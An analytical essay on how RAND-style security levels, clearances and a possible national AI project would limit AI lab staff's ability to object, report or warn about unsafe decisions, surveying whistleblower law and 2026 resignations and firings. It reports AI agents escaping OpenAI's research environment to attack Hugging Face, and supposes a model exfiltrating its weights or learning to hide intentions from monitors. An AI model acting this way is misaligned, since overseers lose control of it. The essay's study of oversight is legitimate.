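# How state-grade security and government AI projects could limit employee dissent

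## How AI staff challenge unsafe decisions today

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some policy researchers and officials want them to adopt state-grade security, which is strong enough to hold off the most capable national intelligence services. Others want a national AI project, in which a government would direct or own the work. Either plan would bring security clearances, walled-off teams, polygraphs and classified information into laboratories that have mostly run like ordinary technology companies. Staff are among the few people who can see an unsafe decision while someone can still reverse it, and each of these controls would affect some way they can now challenge one. Dissent means any such challenge, whether it is an objection in a meeting or a warning to the public.

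A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of text, images and code through a data centre and adjusting billions of numbers until the model answers well. Those numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product, and they fit on a few storage drives. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can remove the developer's safeguards with a little further training. This is why foreign intelligence services are interested in weights, and why RAND, an American research institute, grades defences against those services on a scale of security levels. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the California definitions, under which the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" if it leads to injury or loss of property.

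AI companies have working models well before the public can use them, often in versions that lack the public safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI that the company deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and experiments. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on such experimental models broke out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff are usually the only people who can notice trouble at that stage, but they don't always notice it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, and Bonta alleges that the company had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks.

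### Six routes

An employee who thinks a decision is unsafe can object internally, refuse to do the work, organise with colleagues, resign, report to an authority, or tell the public. Employees often combine these options, and the order in which they try them considerably affects how employers and courts treat them.

Objecting internally is the easiest way for staff to challenge a decision, but the hardest to study, since most objections never become public. In one that did, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign actors from stealing its secrets, and shared it with board members. OpenAI fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the memo was a major reason for his firing; OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to it.

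Employees can refuse to do work they object to. In 2018, according to Bloomberg, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division declined to build an "air gap", a physical separation between sets of computers that Google wanted in order to win sensitive military contracts. A senior executive postponed the feature. The engineers objected to the customer rather than to an unsafe model, but in both cases refusal works when managers cannot easily give the task to someone else.

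That same year more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Collective action can be very strong, but it can work against safety oversight as well as for it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had removed Sam Altman as chief executive stepped down. The staff defeated the only body with the formal power to overrule a chief executive on safety grounds, and Altman was back within days.

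AI staff have reported concerns to an authority less often, partly because for years there was hardly any authority to report to. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and seek its consent before telling federal authorities what they knew. The commission could judge whether those agreements were lawful, but it had no power to decide whether a model was safe.

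The best-known example of public disclosure is an open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, had refused to promise never to disparage it, even though he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Kelsey Piper reported them in Vox that May, and the letter came out within weeks. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

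The signers argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have only weak duties to share it. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, in their view, because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked the companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money already earned;
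- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body;
- to let staff voice concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last of these is the most radical. A company that accepted it would be letting employees break its confidentiality rules, as a last resort, when they judged something to be dangerous. A state would be far less likely to agree to this if it had classified the same information.

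### The departures of autumn 2026

Staff can challenge decisions by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), left Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon criticized the safety work at both companies as too weak for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

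Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, gave the reply that drew attention. Speaking personally, Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was a form of public disclosure by a current employee. Joe Benton had quit Anthropic's safety team shortly before, and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. A resignation like this moves expertise to a body that outsiders can consult.

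David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3 calling the company's culture "broken". Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the essay's argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more powerful. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

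Coxon and Robinson argued mostly about culture and competition, which departing employees can discuss without revealing much confidential detail. That is probably part of why resignation letters focus on these topics. Outsiders learn that an informed person is alarmed, but less about which decision caused the alarm.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked other researchers to leave too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough. He concedes the main argument for staying, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. If the people most willing to object all leave, those who remain will have that information but be less willing to object. But Bengio also quotes Coxon, who said the colleagues who remained had accepted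 the race and put their heads down. Employees who see a danger but have already decided not to contest it are a weak safeguard too. Whether it is better to stay depends on whether employees still have effective ways to object.

### What every route needs

Four things recur in these cases, and the want of any one is often enough to sink an attempt.

1. Knowledge of the problem. Somebody has to see the test result, the log or the launch plan, and understand it well enough to recognise a danger.
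2. Permission to speak. Contracts, company rules and the law have to leave room for telling whoever needs to hear.
3. A recipient able to understand and act. A manager, a board, a regulator or the public must be able to grasp the problem and have some power to change the decision.
4. Protection from ruinous loss. Dissent nearly always costs something, but few people will speak if it costs them their savings, their profession or their liberty.

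The routes depend on these needs to different degrees. Someone who resigns without explanation needs hardly any permission but learns nothing new after leaving. A group letter spreads the risk of punishment, provided that colleagues know enough of the same facts to sign. The third need, a recipient who can both understand the evidence and act on it, is the one that most often goes unmet despite good intentions. METR can understand a monitoring failure but cannot order a fix, while a financial regulator has authority but may not be able to interpret the evidence.

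### What private secrecy already costs

A fair assessment of state-grade security compares it with current conditions at private companies, where staff already face limits on what they can say. They sign confidentiality agreements, and employers investigate leaks, restrict access to files and dismiss people.

OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the end of September 2026. The company told CBS that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to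 examine the incident independently.

The three researchers responded on October 8 with a four-page open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The letter was therefore both an internal objection and a public disclosure. They denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about worries that OpenAI could not properly monitor its new Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that the company gave this reason only orally. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said the stated reason was opening an executive's email, using access that the company had granted for recruiting and that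 Wang had since asked the IT department to remove. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI responded that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specifics.

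The public record does not settle who is right, and OpenAI may have enforced a sensible rule against people who broke it. But colleagues who cannot tell which act broke the rule have reason to avoid anything close to it, and to cut back on contact with outside evaluators that the company itself had arranged. The three wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". In both accounts, the stated reason was the handling of information, and nobody had to decide whether the safety concerns were sound. Clearances and classification would give an employer many more such rules, with heavier penalties.

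### The law at the end of 2026

California has the most specific protection. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. It also may not retaliate against an employee who makes such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

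The remedies give employees some protection. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order must consider the chilling effect on other staff.

SB 53's definitions narrow these protections considerably. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could mean a large share of a laboratory's staff or just a few members of its safety team. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,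 radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify, however large. Employees are protected when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem, but not when they go to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

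Other staff are covered by California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency. SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, so an engineer can use this protection to tell the authorities that the company has misled the public or hidden an incident. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts, but not those who refuse work that is dangerous but lawful.

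Neither law covers contractors, though companies often use them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. A California Assembly analysis lists removing contractors among the amendments to SB 53. The state labour commissioner can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the main deterrent is an employee's lawsuit. LawAI also doubts that a report would achieve much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and the emergency office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025, would add federal protection.

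SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion matters especially for a national AI project, because an employee who saw a grave danger in a lawful federal programme might find that the danger did not qualify as a catastrophic risk under the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will require frontier developers to publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections among its contents, but a wiki is weak authority for what a statute contains. New York's general whistleblower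 law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is a more certain source of protection. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even where nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person is enough. Section 740 also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, which makes it a better fit for AI staff than much of SB 53. Section 740 does not protect employees who go to the press.

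The European Union goes further than either American state in protecting whistleblowers. Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* applies the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to breaches of the Act, and people who report them have had explicit protection since August 2, 2026. A guide to the rules by Koivula and Koch lists employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among those protected. Whistleblowers may report inside the organisation or to national authorities, and may go public in certain cases, such as when there is an urgent public interest or a risk of retaliation.

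Staff in Europe can also report to the EU's AI Office, which has enforcement powers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since the same date the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office promises to acknowledge reports made through its whistleblower tool within seven working days and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Hugging Face attack lasted two and a half days, so a similar incident could be over long before the person who reported it receives feedback.

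The European whistleblower protection depends on a breach of the EU AI Act, so it does not cover reports of dangers that the Act does not address. A researcher on a Californian contract would probably struggle to enforce the protection against an American employer. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information unchanged.

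## The staff controls in plans to protect weights and research secrets

Two RAND reports give the most detailed public account of what state-grade security would require of AI staff. The first, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The second, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train.

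Both reports describe five levels of security, SL1 to SL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights, and define each by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Level 3 should stop ten professional criminals with $1 million, and also a hostile employee. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies, each roughly equal to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. Level 5 should stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers these as rough benchmarks and leaves others to decide which level a given model or secret needs.

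### What each level would require

Most of the measures concern encryption, networks and hardware. The table leaves those out and lists the main ones that employees would feel.

| Level | To protect weights (2024) | To protect insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic security training; access to sensitive systems only for the relevant groups | Secrecy agreements that explicitly cover insights and related design and evaluation material |
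| 2 | Regular mandatory training; fake phishing attacks to catch careless staff; monitoring software on devices that reach the internal network | Sensitive research shared only with people who need it; reminders of secrecy duties on departure; a protected way to report security concerns |
| 3 | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems; an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments with codewords and a separate secrecy agreement for each; screening of new hires; software that flags unusual behaviour; random spot checks |
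| 4 | A programme matching the US National Insider Threat Policy; a stricter one, matching the Personnel Reliability Program, for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests | Review of publications and social media; reporting of relationships; travel approval; surveillance of movements and communications; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to TS/SCI; physical protection for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material | Government clearance or equivalent vetting; no remote work; work in only one top compartment at a time; tighter travel limits; possibly living on site |

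An ordinary employee would start to notice the controls at Security Level 3 (SL3). The company tells staff that it monitors their interactions with the weights, and it may warn them that it will aggressively prosecute tampering, even when the cause is negligence. It also trains them in how to report suspicious behaviour, including that of colleagues. RAND supports this with a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of cases, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

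SL3 also limits how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on them under a tight cap on output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Everyone else can still ask the model questions, so most staff could see it behave dangerously. The limits would hinder interpretability researchers more, because they study what happens inside a model and popular software for that work gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids.

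At SL4, RAND models its staff controls on government programmes. Federal agencies that handle classified data must run insider-threat programmes under the National Insider Threat Policy, and RAND would apply something similar to every employee who can access the company's network or code. For staff with direct access to weights, it wants an equivalent of the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses to judge whether people who work with nuclear weapons are dependable. This would come with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND recommends integrity tests because some kinds seem to deter misconduct, though it concedes that nobody is sure how well the tests predict misconduct.

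TS/SCI stands for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. Top Secret is the highest of the three main American classification levels. Sensitive Compartmented Information is intelligence material that agencies keep in separate compartments, and people need approval for each compartment as well as a clearance. RAND applies the TS/SCI standard to the systems that hold the weights but does not require the government to accredit them. A company could therefore build its systems to that standard without formally bringing its staff into the government's clearance system.

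ISL5 goes further by limiting the most sensitive insights to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared Americans, or people who have passed an equivalent check. It also rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals on the staff. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and some of them would lose access to the most important work because of their nationality, regardless of their conduct. They would then lack the knowledge that every route of dissent depends on.

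### Why protecting insights reaches into speech

Weights are hard to steal partly because they are so large. One of the SL3 options gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. A large model can take up a terabyte or more, so a researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need over 80 years to remove a single copy. RAND advises companies to leave a wide margin, because thieves could work together and a compressed or partial copy might still be useful. A limit like this would barely restrict dissent, because a memo, an email to a board member or a message telling a colleague about a failed test takes only a few kilobytes.

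An insight may be only a few sentences long. Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 report said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A company has to control who talks to whom, and where, because a slow network connection can't stop something so short from leaking.

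The rules on communication therefore tighten at each level. ISL2 forbids staff to send sensitive insights by text message or personal email. ISL4 extends the ban to all mobile messaging services, including encrypted ones, and adds review of papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive areas. ISL5 forbids staff to discuss insights outside approved secure areas, even in private. In RAND's illustration of ISL5, a researcher who needs something from another compartment does not know who works there.

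A safety warning is also a few sentences long, and it often contains the same information as a leak. Suppose an engineer finds that a new training method teaches a model to hide its intentions from the software that monitors it. The engineer can hardly explain the danger without describing the method. The report's definition of an algorithmic insight is broad enough to cover this, since it includes any new technique that improves a system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements and made them both easier to use and better aligned. Secrecy agreements would cover evaluation material from ISL1 onwards.

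Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide what information is sensitive, and how much staff can say depends largely on that decision. If a company protects only the methods that make training cheaper, staff could still talk fairly freely about test results and launch decisions. If it also treats safety evaluations as sensitive, nearly every well-informed warning would fall under the same rules as a trade secret. The people who decide what is sensitive may be the ones whose decisions a warning would criticise.

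A company can also protect its weights and its research insights at different levels. The 2026 report gives the example of a company that pursues level 4 for its weights but keeps its insights at level 2. It would still monitor and test its staff, but it would not vet their social media or restrict their travel. This combination deserves more attention than it gets in arguments that treat security as a single quantity, because it puts the strictest controls on the weights and leaves staff much freer to talk.

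### Who counts as an insider threat

Both reports group "disgruntled employees" with cybercrime syndicates among the attackers that level 3 should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention "ideological employees serving a cause" when they describe how an adversary recruits insiders. They count it as unauthorised transfer when an employee who is entitled to know an insight passes it to someone who is not.

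These categories are reasonable for a security team, since spies have often been people with grievances or causes, but a conscientious objector can also fit them. An engineer who describes a training method to an outside evaluator to explain why it is dangerous has made an unauthorised transfer, as has one who sells it. A judge would consider motive, but the controls mostly operate before a case could reach court. The software that ISL3 introduces looks for signs such as a spike in the amount of data someone opens, which an employee gathering evidence for a complaint would also cause.

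ISL4 adds tools for tracing leaks. The company marks each copy of a critical document so that it can be traced to one recipient, and plants slightly altered versions, known as canary traps, to see which one turns up outside. Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. Canary traps would not identify the signers of a general letter like this, because it quoted no documents. An employee who anonymously disclosed the evidence as well would probably soon be identified.

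### Reporting a breach and reporting a danger

RAND's report lists "whistleblower reporting and protection" among its measures at ISL2. The appendix describes it in one sentence: a company should give staff a way to raise "security concerns (including insider abuses)" and protect them from retaliation for doing so. The measure falls under insider-threat mitigation, and its purpose is to help the company catch people who endanger its secrets.

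Read literally, the measure doesn't cover unsafe decisions. An employee could use it to report an executive who copied a training recipe onto a personal laptop. But an employee who saw the same executive approve the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests would have to argue that the launch was a security concern or an insider abuse, and the company could easily disagree. The description includes no recipient outside the company and no remedy for retaliation. ISL3 to ISL5 tighten controls on staff by adding compartments, surveillance and publication review, but they keep this measure without strengthening it.

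The 2024 report has two such measures. At SL3, staff can easily report any security risk to the company's leaders, who will investigate it. At SL4, staff also receive clear instructions on how to report suspected illegitimate access to the weights, including to someone outside the organisation. RAND's example is going to the FBI if a senior company official is involved.

That example implies that the people in charge may be the problem and that staff then need someone else to report to. But it too is limited to access. The FBI can investigate an executive who hands weights to a foreign investor, but it has no obvious role when an executive lawfully decides to train a model that the safety staff think they cannot control. It would also struggle to judge who was right.

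Some events are both security breaches and safety failures. An employee could have reported the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as a security risk under SL3. An AI system that copied its own weights to an outside server would be an even clearer case. The gap is widest for decisions made before anything has gone wrong, which staff could still help to reverse. Examples include decisions to skip a test, shorten an evaluation, or continue training after a worrying result.

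SL4 also gives the security team a veto, "formally and in practice", over decisions about products, networks and the workplace that might weaken security, even when those decisions matter commercially. Neither RAND report gives the safety team an equivalent veto, since safety was outside the reports' scope. If a company adopted the measures as written, its security team could stop a launch over a possible leak, but its safety team could only object to a dangerous launch.

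### The case for the controls

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who worked on both reports, proposed a two-to-three-year government effort to make SL5, the strictest level, achievable. The White House would coordinate the work, which would range from safer chips and software to a government-owned data centre costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo's aim is "optionality", the proposal's term for developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. Without this preparation, the United States would need years to protect a model that suddenly turned out to matter for national security.

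Nevo thinks companies won't do this alone, for two reasons. First, they would bear only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, it wouldn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime. Second, a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind rivals that did not.

Nevo proposes that two federal agencies design a screening process for people with access to sensitive AI systems. This might require changes to the law and "employment law carve-outs", for which the proposal cites nuclear power industry rules as a precedent. Nevo does not say which laws. An exemption allowing deeper background checks would be a modest change, but one that loosened the limits on dismissal could weaken the protections against retaliation that AI staff have only recently gained. The proposal includes a way for staff to contact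 government agencies about threats and suspicious activity, but not about decisions they think are unsafe.

The fear of spies is well founded. RAND asked experts how likely different attackers were to succeed against a typical target. Their rounded scores were above 80% for a top-priority state operation that used bribery or extortion, or that placed its own agent as a job candidate, and between 60% and 80% for bribery and extortion in the routine operations of leading agencies. These are judgements, not measurements, but they explain why so much of the reports is about people. Participants in the 2026 workshop treated human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets, as the most serious category of threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite real cases, including that of a Chinese national whom American prosecutors accused in 2025 of uploading proprietary AI technology from a large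 American company before leaving to start a business.

People who worry about safety have their own reason to want strong security, so some dissenters would welcome many of these measures. If a foreign government steals a model and strips out its safeguards, the company's safety team will have achieved very little, even if it won every internal argument. In a memo to OpenAI's board members, Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that security was too weak.

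The October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer gave supporters of these controls an example. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), OpenAI found a "sophisticated recording device" in one of its San Francisco offices around September 30. ABC News reports that the engineer is charged with secretly installing it, which officials describe as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) identifies the engineer as a Saudi national who joined the company in 2025. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

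If the allegation is true, it matches a threat that the 2026 report had added to RAND's list, hidden recorders in conference rooms and executive offices. Such recorders are ideal for stealing research insights, though almost useless for stealing weights. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, took the case as proof that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

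That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The measures most likely to catch a hidden recorder are room searches, bans on personal devices in secure areas and limits on who may enter those areas. Better vetting might have helped, but that depends on facts that only a trial could bring out. Reviewing publications and social media would not have helped. The case gives companies good reason to adopt some ISL4 measures, mostly the ones that interfere least with dissent.

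### Whether the strictest levels would work

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. The experts differed widely about what that would take. Some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

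Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are closer to the second group. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* called superpower-proof security implausible, and they trust deterrence more, with each great power able to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project. Nevo agrees that no existing facility could both run frontier AI at full use and defend it against a superpower, but treats this as an engineering problem that money and government expertise could solve, which remains untested.

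SL5 can be useful even if it is imperfect, because measures that fail against a billion-dollar operation may still stop a cheaper one. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. Making theft more expensive also forces a state to choose its targets. Whether the extra protection justifies the particular controls that restrict staff, and so could limit dissent, depends on whether those controls protect weights or insights.

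Isolating weights seems more worthwhile than isolating research insights. Weights are large files kept in a few known places, and machines provide much of their protection. Insights are scattered through code, documents and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating them completely is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other researchers find the same thing. The controls that most restrict what staff can say therefore protect the asset that is hardest to protect. Supporters of these controls can reply that algorithmic progress has roughly tripled the effective value of computing power each year, and that a stolen technique can improve every later model a rival trains, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. This is a strong argument for guarding a few exceptional discoveries, but a weaker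 one for putting a whole research staff under ISL4.

RAND's experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because both accepted that security was needed and that strong security would do some of this harm. They differed over whether the secrets were important enough to justify it. Of the 20 experts in that study, one specialised in AI safety and one in AI research, and most of the others came from security engineering, security leadership and related fields. Such a group is better placed to judge how an intelligence service would get in than what happens to internal criticism when staff must report their relationships and submit their posts for approval.

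### What laboratories have adopted

AI companies publish little about how they vet and monitor their own staff, partly because a detailed account would help an attacker. From what is known, they seem to have most of the level 2 controls and some from higher levels.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers have probably already adopted the ISL1 and ISL2 measures, and they consider ISL3 similar to the practices of security-conscious defence contractors. Developers' public commitments were modest when Nevo reviewed them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

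Companies have sometimes gone further than those commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a stricter standard that included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. That July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff, installed fingerprint scanners on some rooms and divided secret projects into "tents", so that employees could discuss a project only with colleagues admitted to it. Tents resemble the compartments of ISL3. These measures fall short of SL4, which would add a reliability programme modelled on the nuclear one and a security team able to overrule product managers.

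The events of autumn 2026 show that the controls are uneven. SL2 already requires security teams to remove permissions that people no longer need. If Jasmine Wang's account of the executive's email is right, OpenAI failed to apply this fairly basic rule and then dismissed an employee for using permissions it had not removed.

OpenAI found the recording device in an executive meeting room at almost the same time as it dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A company will naturally and rightly tighten its rules on sensitive information after such a discovery. But Korbak's dismissal, by Korbak's own account, was over communication with METR. Unless the company writes down what staff may tell an outside evaluator, stricter rules will give the next person in that job more reason to say nothing.

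## Government involvement, from classified contracts to a single national project

A company can guard its model weights strictly and still be an ordinary employer whose researchers can resign and join a rival within days. Government involvement can change that, because a government can set the secrecy rules, pay for the work and, at the extreme, allow only one organisation in the country to do it. Staff would be in a quite different position at each of four degrees of involvement.

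| Degree of involvement | Who employs the staff | Who sets the secrecy rules | Where else staff could do similar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company with strong security | The company | The company, within employment and whistleblower law | Any rival developer, a start-up, a university or an outside evaluator |
| Company with some classified contracts | The company | The government for the contracted work, the company for the rest | Mostly the same places, though staff could not use or discuss the classified part |
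| Company whose core research the government directs | The company, as a contractor | The government, for nearly everything important | Other contractors with government approval, if any work at the frontier |
| One national AI project | The government, a contractor or a merged joint venture | The government | Nowhere at the frontier inside the country |

The large American developers have mostly reached the stage of classified contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and some of these companies have supplied models for classified networks. Only people on the classified work need a clearance, but a researcher who trains a general-purpose model may be unable to find out what a classified customer does with it. The Google engineers who declined to build an air gap in 2018 were objecting to the move into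 classified work.

Lockheed Martin, for example, is a private company that works under government direction. It employs its own engineers, but the Defense Department decides who may see the plans of a secret aircraft. The engineers can still leave to work for Boeing or Northrop Grumman. An AI researcher under similar rules could move to a competitor only if the government kept more than one contractor working on frontier AI.

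Supporters of a national project mostly expect private companies to go on employing the researchers, so the word "nationalisation" can mislead. For a dissenter, who the employer is matters less than whether anyone else in the country is doing the work.

### Three proposals and what they ask of staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the idea of a national project in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. *IV. The Project*, part of his book-length online essay Situational Awareness, predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Aschenbrenner presents the government project mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

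Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. He doubts that the government will simply take them over. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location and accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling secret intelligence) and "reduced freedom to leave". He doesn't say whether they would be less free to leave the site, the job or the country. A rule against leaving the job would remove resignation as a way to dissent, whereas one about the site would be an inconvenience.

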